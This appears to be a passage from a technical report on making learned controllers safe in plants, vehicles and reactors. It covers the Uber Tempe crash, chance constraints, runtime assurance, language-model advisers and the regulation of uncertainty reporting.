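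The observed effect also tests the model. If the model predicted 600 °C with a standard deviation of 4.2 °C and the tube reaches 620 °C, the error is almost five standard deviations, and something is probably wrong. A program that just starts the next cycle from 620 °C ignores this evidence. The reactor adviser NAMAC uses such evidence and can signal a shutdown when its diagnosis and forecast differ too much.

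### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a second-by-second record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

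| Seconds before impact | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
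| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system discarded her tracking history whenever her label changed. Without earlier positions, it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a new history, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it had continuously labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

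The constant relabelling was strong evidence that the labels were unreliable, yet each path prediction relied on the current label alone. Her measured positions did not depend on whether the system labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle. The system could have calculated from those positions that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Braking within those limits could not, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

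The braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, mattered as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once under these limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. But the most serious loss was the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the prediction of a collision.

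Uber also changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the crash's sensor data through the new software and reported that the system would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included other improvements, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

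The system's fallback was the operator, who was looking down for five of the last six seconds. According to records, her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, another possible fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensor performance. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

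### Chance constraints

Uber's system acted on one label at a time, with no allowance for the chance that the label was wrong. A chance constraint builds that allowance into the rule. It permits an action only if the probability of crossing a limit is no higher than a chosen figure. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, this means requiring

mean + z × standard deviation ≤ limit

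where z depends on the chosen probability. For a risk of 0.1%, z is 3.09. The table applies the rule to the furnace, using the ensemble's two standard deviations for a burner setting with a predicted temperature of 600 °C.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.2 °C | 28.6 °C |
| Mean + 3.09 standard deviations | 613 °C | 688 °C |
| Allowed under a 650 °C limit? | Yes | No |

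In the unfamiliar state, the controller would have to choose a setting with a predicted temperature of at most 562 °C. The plant therefore loses output when the model is uncertain, which gives its owners a reason to collect data in that state. As at Lake Mendocino, people have to agree on how much risk to accept.

The rule is reliable only if the standard deviation is. With the faulty training thermocouple that read 40 °C too low, the bound in the familiar state should be 653 °C, but the check still calculates 613 °C and allows the action.

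The bound also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, but for a 0.1% risk it raises the multiplier on the standard deviation from 3.09, the value for a normal distribution, to 31.6. Even in the familiar state, the bound is then about 733 °C, so the furnace could not run at 600 °C. Engineers usually need some evidence about the tail of the errors to get a bound that is both safe and usable.

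The 0.1% risk also applies to each decision separately. Suppose the controller makes a decision every ten minutes, always at the limit the rule allows, and the errors are independent. The chance of overheating the tube at least once in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴, or about 13%. To keep the daily risk at 0.1%, z must rise to about 4.3. The bound in the familiar state rises only to about 618 °C, but this calculation depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which no furnace has enough records to check.

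Sometimes no available setting satisfies the constraint, for instance when an unfamiliar state arises with the tube already at 630 °C. The controller then needs a fallback action.

### Fallback controllers and safety filters

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while an instructor shouted at the student to recover. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Tempe, by contrast, the safeguard was a person who was supposed to catch the software's errors.

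In runtime assurance, a primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, issues commands aimed at performance. A runtime monitor checks the system's state and each proposed command, and a fallback controller takes over when a command would be unsafe. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the benefit as isolating unverified components. Engineers can then verify the monitor and fallback once, without repeating the work when the primary controller is retrained or becomes more complicated.

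The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car still satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can keep the system within the limits for all time.

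For the furnace, suppose that after the fuel is cut, the tube goes on heating at a rate that falls steadily to zero over 10 seconds. A tube that was heating at r degrees a second then gains another 5r degrees. Its temperature T is therefore in the safe set only if

T + 5r ≤ 650

A tube at 645 °C and heating at 2 °C per second is still below the limit, but it will peak at 655 °C whatever the fallback controller does.

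Now suppose the tube is at 638 °C and the learned controller proposes a setting that would heat it at 3 °C a second. With that setting, the tube would reach 653 °C even if the fallback cut the fuel immediately afterwards. A monitor that can only switch controllers would reject the setting and hand the furnace to the fallback. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the system in the safe set:

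choose the command u that minimises |u − proposed command|, subject to the next state being in the safe set

For this furnace, the filter would reduce the heating rate to 2.4 °C a second and leave the learned controller in charge, which would interrupt production less than the switch. However, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, whereas the switch only has to test a condition.

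Unlike a chance constraint, both methods work without an uncertainty estimate from the learned model. An overconfident network can still output a bad setting, but its confidence does not affect whether the monitor accepts that setting.

### What the safeguards assume

Hobbs and colleagues call a mechanism assured only if its output is always verifiably safe. The guarantee then holds for any primary controller, but it is still about a mathematical model of the plant. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails, starting from a tube at 640 °C that is heating at 2 °C a second, for which the monitor calculates a peak of exactly 650 °C.

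| Assumption | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model is correct | Scale in the tube slows cooling, so heating takes 15 seconds to stop | Peak of 655 °C |
| The sensors work | The thermocouple reads 40 °C low | The monitor sees 600 °C and does nothing |
| There is time to switch | Detecting the problem and closing the valve take 3 seconds | Peak of 656 °C |
| There is a safe state to reach | Cutting the fuel endangers another unit that needs the heat | The tube survives but the plant may not |

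Engineers can allow for an inexact plant model by specifying a range of possible behaviour. If heating takes 10 to 15 seconds to stop, the rule T + 7.5r ≤ 650 covers the whole range. The filter then intervenes earlier, which reduces the furnace's usable operating region. If the range is too wide, the safe set can become so small that the furnace cannot run.

A slow sensor or valve needs a similar margin, but a sensor that gives wrong readings is harder to guard against. Ideally, the monitor should have its own thermocouple, of a different type from the one the learned controller uses.

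Some systems have no safe state that is easy to reach. A furnace can cool down, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Uber's design treated handing control to the operator as safe, but it was safe only if she was watching.

Hobbs and colleagues do not present runtime assurance as a replacement for confidence in the primary controller. A controller that constantly triggers its fallback will perform badly, and each intervention is another chance for one of these assumptions to fail.

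### Demonstrations on reactors, tokamaks and data centres

A design from Idaho National Laboratory combines a learned controller with a conventional safeguard. *A digital twin framework for generation-IV reactors* (2025) describes the design, a digital twin of a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, sets the reactor's power targets, taking component wear into account. A "reference governor" then adjusts these targets to keep pump flow and temperatures within their limits. If the controller set a target of full power but a pump could safely support only 90%, the governor would lower the target to 90%.

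The governor acts on the power target rather than on each command to a pump or valve. This suits supervisory control because power targets change slowly. The twin also uses Bayesian filtering to keep its simulation consistent with measurements. Its three case studies cover a year of operation with planned maintenance, short-term corrections from frequent measurements, and recalibration after a sudden change in conditions. All three are simulated, so they show that the parts can work together but not that the limits would hold in a physical plant.

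In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) connected their models to a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana through a two-way link. They demonstrated real-time state estimates and short-term forecasts over a full operating cycle. The design also provides for predictive control and recommended actions, but they describe their results as groundwork for demonstrating further functions. Their requirements include uncertainty estimates and a forecast that reaches far enough ahead to evaluate a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

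Learned models have already influenced real plasmas in tokamaks. Sonker and colleagues used them on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to try to prevent tearing modes, instabilities that can lead to a disruption. A neural network predicted how the plasma would evolve, and a Gaussian process corrected its predictions after each experiment, or "shot". The method then chose a microwave heating pattern for the next shot.

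It avoided tearing modes in four of eight shots, compared with 14 of 61 earlier shots (23%) with similar settings. Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. If the true success rate were still 23%, the chance of at least four successes in eight independent shots would be about 9%.

The method used uncertainty in the opposite way to a chance constraint. It chose the heating pattern with the highest value of

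predicted stable time + α × standard deviation

where α is a positive number that sets how much to explore. Suppose one pattern has a predicted stable time of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 2.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 1, the scores are 3.2 and 3.8, so the method tries the less certain pattern. This makes sense in an experiment that can survive a failed shot and needs to learn quickly. A power plant would subtract the standard deviation instead, which gives 2.8 and 1.8 and reverses the choice.

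The heating pattern also stayed fixed during each shot, so the method could not respond to unexpected changes in the plasma. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a system on the same tokamak that runs in real time, from processing sensor signals to sending the final commands. Its experiments included a reinforcement-learning controller and a program that predicts tearing modes and acts to prevent them.

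Shi and colleagues tested whether a model that forecasts a plasma well also produces a good controller. They trained neural networks to imitate a physics-based simulator, trained controllers inside those networks, and then ran the controllers in the original simulator. They tested each controller under six conditions, in runs of up to 0.4 seconds.

| What varied in the training data | Forecast error | Runs completed | Length of the shortest run |
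|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 94% of the full time |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 68% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 43% |

A fourth network, trained on data in which neither varied, had the highest forecast error, 0.829, and its controller completed only 4 of 6 runs. But among the three networks in the table, the one with the lowest forecast error produced the controller that failed earliest. This is probably because a controller steers the plasma into states that were rare in the data, where small forecast errors change the next command and then accumulate. The completion rate does not show this difference because it counts a failure near the end the same as one halfway through.

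The comparison used one controller for each data set and one run for each condition, so repeating it could change the ranking. Two of the networks also received the physics settings as input. No controller in the comparison ran on hardware. Voltage and current limits, interlocks and a conventional fallback controller protect EXL-50U, the Chinese tokamak that the simulator represents.

Data-centre cooling is an older example of direct control of real equipment. Google first used a model to recommend cooling settings to its operators. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a newer version was controlling the cooling of several data centres directly, with average energy savings of about 30% by their own figures. Every five minutes, the system predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those in which it had low confidence. The local control system then checked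 the chosen action against the operators' limits, and operators could take back control at any time. A cooling plant reacts slowly and has well-understood safe settings, so it is a much easier case than a tokamak or a car.

### Language models that advise operators

In 2026, developers were also connecting language models to reactor and grid simulations, mainly as advisers. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, a language-model assistant that retrieves technical knowledge, monitors a reactor's digital twin and suggests steps to the operator, who decides. Its developer, Zavier Ndum Ndum, presents the twin as a virtual testbed, partly because many of the advanced reactors it could represent do not exist yet.

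*Advances In AI for Science*, slides from the US Department of Energy's laboratories, presents a similar tool for power grids called GridMind. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and specialised agents run weather, outage and grid analyses to produce a ranked list of recommendations. The agents use physics-based programs for the calculations, so the answer does not have to come from the language model's memory.

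The slides also describe LUMINA, a separate model that screens possible grid failures. It checks about 42,900 scenarios in five minutes, while a conventional solver checks about 30. A physics simulation then rechecks the scenarios LUMINA rates as most dangerous. This catches false alarms but not misses, because a dangerous scenario that LUMINA rates as safe is never simulated. Simulating a random sample of the scenarios rated as safe would show how often this happens.

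*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes barring generative AI, including language models, from controlling high-consequence systems autonomously. A language model could recommend an action, but a human "command broker" would have to make the final decision. The paper comes from a working group of industrial suppliers and other specialists hosted by the International Society of Automation, but it is not the society's official position.

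For some functions, the group is wary even of advice from AI. It says regulators should restrict AI that "supports or controls" safety-related functions in nuclear plants, as well as AI that affects the organisations responsible for balancing the grid and keeping it reliable. Under a strict reading, this could cover GridMind's recommendations if those organisations used them. Other applications, such as power generation, would need a case-by-case assessment.

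Under these proposals, an assistant such as AROMA-GPT could search manuals, run simulations and draft a recommendation, but not move a control rod. Engineers can enforce this by giving the assistant read-only access to plant data and no connection to the actuators. An instruction in the model's prompt would be a much weaker safeguard, because the model might not follow it.

### Whether to bar learned models from safety functions

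The working group argues for a ban because of the difficulty of verification. In the 1990s, nuclear engineers found that the software in proposed digital replacements for analogue circuits was too large to verify with formal methods. Input can take so many paths through a complex program that nobody can rule out a dangerous one. Generative models are far more complex, and they can respond differently to the same input.

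Hobbs and colleagues accept that engineers often cannot prove a neural network safe, but argue that an independent safeguard makes such proof unnecessary. They see this approach as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers.

The two positions are closer than they look. The working group describes how engineers made some high-impact digital systems acceptable by wrapping them in a simple logic device that they could test fully. This approach is very similar to runtime assurance. Neither side proposes replacing the simple device with a neural network. For the gas turbine, both could accept a learned controller that sets the fuel flow, provided a conventional trip still cuts the fuel if flashback begins.

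They disagree about whether a generative model with such a wrapper may act without human approval. The working group says it may not, because the model's answers vary. But variation is a poor test of safety, because a trained network with fixed weights can give the same wrong output every time, and a controller whose commands vary can be safe if a verified filter limits every one of them. A better test is whether engineers can verify the safeguard for every command the model could send.

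A safeguard must also be more reliable if the model needs it more often. If a learned controller pushed the gas turbine harder and caused flashback once a year instead of once every 10 years, the trip could fail on at most 0.0002 of demands instead of 0.002, which would raise the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The controller's quality therefore still matters, even though a safeguard limits the damage a poor controller can do.

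Some plants can avoid the risks of a learned controller because a conventional one performs nearly as well. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a test for this that is run before any training. The test simulates a conventional controller that uses an approximate model of the plant, and compares its cost with that of an ideal controller that knows every disturbance in advance. If the costs are 100 and 97, perfect knowledge would lower the cost by only 3%, so reinforcement learning could bring little improvement. If the gap is large, the test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a learned controller could exploit or are just noise. The test measures performance rather than safety, but there is no reason to accept extra risk from a controller that brings no benefit.

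The dispute is hardest to settle when the safeguard has to recognise something complicated. A thermocouple and a simple rule can protect a furnace tube, but finding a pedestrian in a camera image is too complex for a simple rule. A strict ban on learned models in safety functions would rule out automatic braking that relies on them, even where it prevents deaths. Allowing them means accepting a safeguard that nobody can fully verify. Its value then depends on making different mistakes from the main system, so it needs separate sensors and separately developed software, as well as authority over the brakes. Volvo's emergency braking might have provided such a safeguard in Tempe, but Volvo and Uber had not designed their systems to work at the same time.

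## What an uncertainty report must say and how people use it

When a model advises a person, its uncertainty estimate is useful only if that person can tell what to do with it. Suppose the screen beside the compressor reads "Sound: 92% confident". If this means the compressor has an 8% chance of failing within the hour, the risk is 16 times the shutdown threshold of 0.5%, and the operator should act at once. If it means the model was right in 92% of its tests, the operator has learned almost nothing about the risk in the next hour.

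### Working back from the decision

A designer can decide whether to include an item in a report by asking whether any value it might take would change what the reader does. For the compressor, operators should inspect when the chance of failure within the hour is between about 0.05% and 90%. If no inspector is available, they should shut down when it is above 0.5%. The table shows a report designed around these limits, with invented figures.

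| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and time horizon | Chance that the compressor fails between 14:00 and 15:00 if it keeps running |
| Estimate | 8% (the five networks in the ensemble range from 4% to 13%) |
| Observed frequency at similar ratings | 22 of 250 inspections found a compressor about to fail (8.8%; 95% interval 6% to 13%) |
| Record in the dangerous cases | 57 of 60 known failures had a rating above 0.05% in the hour before |
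| Uncertainty included | Sensor noise; disagreement among the five networks |
| Uncertainty left out | Faults in sensors that all five networks use; types of failure missing from the training records |
| Operational domain | Load, speed and inlet temperature are within the tested ranges |
| Last comparison with outcomes | 28 February 2026, using a year of inspections on 40 compressors of this type |
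| Permitted action | Inspect now. If no inspector is free, shut down |

The time horizon alone can reverse the decision. An 8% chance of failure within a week is about 0.05% an hour, roughly the level at which an inspection becomes worth its cost. An operator who mistook a weekly figure for an hourly one would order many needless inspections, and one who made the opposite mistake could skip a needed inspection and wreck the compressor.

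The observed frequency should come from cases with similar ratings because an average over all ratings can hide a harmful error near a threshold, as expected calibration error can.

For a model that outputs a range or a prediction set, the equivalent entry is its nominal and observed coverage, with a separate figure for the dangerous cases. A furnace operator who knows that the 99% ranges contain the true value only 55% of the time when the tube is scaled has a reason to check the tube for scale.

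The record of known failures matters most when the current rating is low. Three of the 60 failures came without a useful warning, so even a rating of 0.01% does not rule out a failure, and the plant should keep its routine inspections. With only 60 failures on record, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

Operators can use the list of omitted sources to see which other evidence still matters. If the training records contain no seal failures, a low rating does not justify ignoring oil around a seal.

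The date matters because a repair or a new sensor may have changed the machine since the last check. Designers should avoid labelling this line "last calibrated". In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to agree better with reference data, and instrument technicians use the word for adjusting a sensor. Neither adjustment shows whether the machine fails in 8% of the hours rated 8%.

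Without the last line, each operator would have to work out the thresholds from costs that may not be on the screen. The plant has to update that line whenever the costs change.

### What existing rules require

Existing rules contain two duties that are easy to confuse, reporting how well a model performs on average and reporting the uncertainty of each result. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of the 400 trial patients who have it. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 87% to 93%. With 4,000 such patients, the interval would narrow to about 89% to 91%, but a doctor would still not know whether the model's next "healthy" result is wrong.

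Laboratories have long reported uncertainty for each result. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, usually called the GUM, first appeared in 1993, and its main text dates from 2008 in its present form. A laboratory lists the sources of error in a measurement, expresses each as a standard deviation and combines them. If the sources are independent and each shifts the result directly, the combined figure is

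u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

The laboratory then multiplies u by a coverage factor k, often 2, to get the margin it reports. If a furnace thermocouple has errors of 2 °C from noise, 3 °C from its certificate and 6 °C from its position, u is √(4 + 9 + 36), or 7 °C. The laboratory reports 640 ± 14 °C and states that k is 2 and that the range should contain the true temperature with a probability of about 95%.

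The GUM also distinguishes Type A estimates, which come from the statistics of repeated readings, from Type B estimates, which come from anything else, such as a manufacturer's certificate. The two types describe how the laboratory got each estimate, so they do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Laboratories are supposed to correct known biases before they combine the remaining uncertainties, but they cannot correct a bias nobody has noticed. A thermocouple with an unnoticed bias that makes it read 40 °C too low would still get a margin of 14 °C.

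NASA-STD-7009B is closer to machine learning because it covers all kinds of models that support critical decisions, meaning those that could significantly affect human safety or mission success. The standard requires analysts who report a result to a decision-maker to include a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, a description in words, or a clear statement that neither exists. They must also explain how they obtained the estimate. If they used the model outside the conditions in which they validated it, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the result. NASA (2026) has since issued a handbook on complying with this version of the standard.

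NASA sets no minimum level of quality, so an analyst can comply by admitting that the uncertainty is unknown. This requirement is weak, but the decision-maker at least learns not to treat the result as exact. NASA recommends, but does not require, listing the physical effects that the uncertainty analysis left out. For a failure model, that list may be the most important part, because the omitted effects include the errors that all members of an ensemble share.

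US guidance on medical devices concentrates on average performance. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends that device labels give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, such as sensitivity, and explain how performance differs between groups of patients, sites and types of equipment. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the label should explain how users can see the current setting. This would help with a model like Epic's sepsis score, which needs very different thresholds at different hospitals.

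In the draft, the FDA asks for less about individual predictions. It wants a device's public summary to describe the statistical confidence of its predictions "as applicable", but this does not oblige the manufacturer to show the doctor a figure for each patient. The agency also says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps its reviewers interpret those outputs, and it suggests studies that repeat a measurement on the same patient. Such a study would expose a device that gives a 20% risk from one scan and 60% from another taken minutes later, but not one that gives the same wrong answer both times.

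The draft is not binding, and the FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list", the lower of two priority groups. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

In the European Union, Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act set the main reporting duties for high-risk systems. The provider's instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and help users interpret the output. Neither article mentions an uncertainty estimate for each output. A provider could argue that one accuracy figure in a manual is enough, but a regulator might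 reply that users can't interpret a failure warning without knowing how likely it is to be right.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

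| Rules | Average performance | Uncertainty of each result | Legal force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUM | Not its subject | Numerical margin with its coverage factor | Voluntary, though contracts and other standards often require it |
| NASA-STD-7009B | Records of validation and its limits | Number, description, or statement that none exists | Binding on NASA projects for critical decisions |
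| FDA draft | Metrics with confidence intervals, including by subgroup | Description in the public summary, as applicable | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy and metrics in the instructions | No explicit duty | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

None of these rules would require the whole specimen report, and none requires a line linking the current estimate to an action, although the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how users should use an output.

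### The medical case for uncertainty on each prediction

Medical researchers had asked for more than this well before the FDA's draft. In *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (2019), Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov argued that medicine needs a formal discipline of uncertainty estimation like the one for maintaining nuclear weapons. They noted that such a discipline is harder to build for machine learning because there is often no well-understood theory behind a model's predictions.

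Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that a medical model should be able to abstain so that someone takes a second look, just as doctors ask a colleague about an unusual case. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do this. They compare such models to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall, without the "cone of uncertainty" that officials use to plan evacuations.

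Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart-disease model on random resamplings of the same data to show what a single risk figure leaves out. One patient's estimated risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the versions, while another's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. They suggest flagging the patient with the larger spread for more information before anyone makes a decision.

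Whether that is the right patient to flag depends on the decision. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 50%, and each patient's true risk is normally distributed around the estimate. The chance that the true risk is below the cut-off is then about 26% for the patient at 55% and 16% for the patient at 65%. More information is therefore more likely to change the treatment of the patient at 55%, who has the smaller spread, although a mistake about the other patient would tend to be larger. Doctors given only a standard deviation would have to work this out themselves, so a useful report would give the chance that the true risk is on the other side of the cut-off from the estimate.

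When a model abstains, Kompa and colleagues would still let the doctor see its estimate, along with a signal that a person needs to look at the case. They also expect a model to be uncertain about patients unlike those in its training data, such as someone with mirrored organs. But many models become more confident on unfamiliar inputs, as the vibration classifier did, so abstention also needs a detector for such inputs.

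Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed work published mainly since 2020 and found many methods, most of them for the training stage, but concluded that using uncertainty estimates in clinical applications is still not common practice. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (August 2026) still listed calibrated uncertainty, tied to the thresholds at which doctors change treatment, as a requirement for appropriate reliance on AI. Regulation may be part of the reason for this slow adoption, because a manufacturer that can get a device approved on its average performance has little commercial reason to add a figure that makes some of the device's predictions look weak.

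### Experiments on people

The case for reporting uncertainty assumes that it helps people make better decisions. *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) is one of the clearest tests of this assumption. In its three experiments, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and chose each night between paying to salt the roads and risking a larger penalty if ice formed. As in the compressor problem, precaution is worthwhile even when the bad outcome is unlikely.

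Participants given temperature forecasts with uncertainty estimates made better decisions than those given a single temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Advice on whether to salt the roads did not help on its own, but combining it with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results. This supports putting both the 8% and "inspect now" in the compressor report. But the participants were not professional road managers, and the penalties were part of a game.

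In other experiments, people relied on a model more sensibly but did not make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, asked online participants to predict people's incomes with a model's help. Confidence scores helped participants trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their assisted decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that accuracy also depends on whether people have knowledge that the model lacks.

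A confidence score only identifies the cases that need more knowledge, so its benefit depends on what the user can find out about them. Suppose a model is right in 95% of 80 confident cases and 60% of 20 uncertain ones, for a total of 88 correct answers out of 100. The score lets the user take over the 20 uncertain cases. If the user is also right in 60% of them, the total is still 88. If the user can run a further test and is right in 85% of them, the total rises to 93. An operator who can inspect the compressor will therefore gain more from the score than one who can only look at the same sensor readings as the model.

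Experts can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a tool that explains its predictions, with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. On average, they rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with the tool (p = 0.018), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The study tested explanations rather than uncertainty estimates, and with only 16 participants it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a clinician who becomes more confident but no more accurate could be less likely to order a test that would have caught a mistake.

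These results are a reason to be cautious about measuring success by trust. The FDA cites evidence that appropriate information about a device more than doubles people's willingness to use it. Greater willingness helps patients only if people use the device in the right cases.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts answered nine questions about images of blood cells. For each question, they saw the image, the model's label and an uncertainty score, and stated how far they agreed with the label. When the label was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

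This shows that experts can still accept wrong answers when they see an uncertainty score. We can't tell whether the score helped, because no group saw only the labels. Even if all thirty responses were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and they were not independent because they came from the same five people.

Results for prediction sets are mixed. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) had 600 online participants label images with no help, with a prediction set, or with a fixed number k of the model's top labels. People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the top k labels on images like those in the training data, but more accurate on unfamiliar images, whatever the size of the set. Participants also tended to rely too much on the model's predictions, even when these were poorly calibrated.

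*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit from a preregistered randomised trial. The trial compared conformal sets, which grow with the model's uncertainty, with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets. Because coverage was the same, the benefit probably came from the varying size, which indicates to users which cases are difficult.

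The two experiments do not show that prediction sets help in general. The advantage on unfamiliar images is encouraging for safety-critical use, because a model's own probabilities are least reliable on such images. But the coverage guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration data, so the evidence for this advantage is only experimental.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that results are mixed for a more basic reason, because it is unclear how coverage relates to a decision-maker's goals. Suppose the compressor's prediction set contains both "sound" and "about to fail", with 99% coverage. The operator can't tell from this whether the chance of failure is 0.6% or 60%. If the only options are running and stopping, both figures justify a shutdown. But if the shutdown could be delayed briefly, the plant might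 accept the delay at 0.6% and not at 60%.

Most of these experiments also count every error equally, although letting a compressor run to destruction is far worse than labelling a dog as the wrong breed. The people labelling images also met difficult cases all the time, while a plant operator might see one real failure in several years. It is therefore unclear how far the results apply to control rooms, but the finding that people accept wrong predictions too readily is a reasonable warning.

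### Overload and blame

An operator with 30 other alarms on the screen will not read all nine lines of the specimen report. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex, inconsistent or poorly integrated into their work, and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect.

The standards give conflicting advice on how much information to report. The GUM advises laboratories to err on the side of too much, while the FDA warns manufacturers that extra information can detract from understanding and that a badly designed display can mislead. Specifying the reader largely resolves the conflict. The GUM's advice suits another laboratory that may need to recalculate a result years later, with no time pressure, whereas a control-room operator may have only a minute to read the report.

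One solution is to divide the report into layers. Only the probability, the check on the operational domain and the permitted action change from hour to hour, so the screen could show just these:

*8% chance of failure in the next hour. Conditions within tested range. Inspect now, or shut down if no inspector is free.*

The rest can go behind a button for the engineer who maintains the model. The cancer-genomics paper similarly argues for displays that support routine decisions and also allow closer study of difficult cases, because laboratory specialists, tumour boards and doctors advising patients need different things. Users may never open the second layer, so anything that could cancel the recommended action, such as a reading outside the tested range, has to appear in the first.

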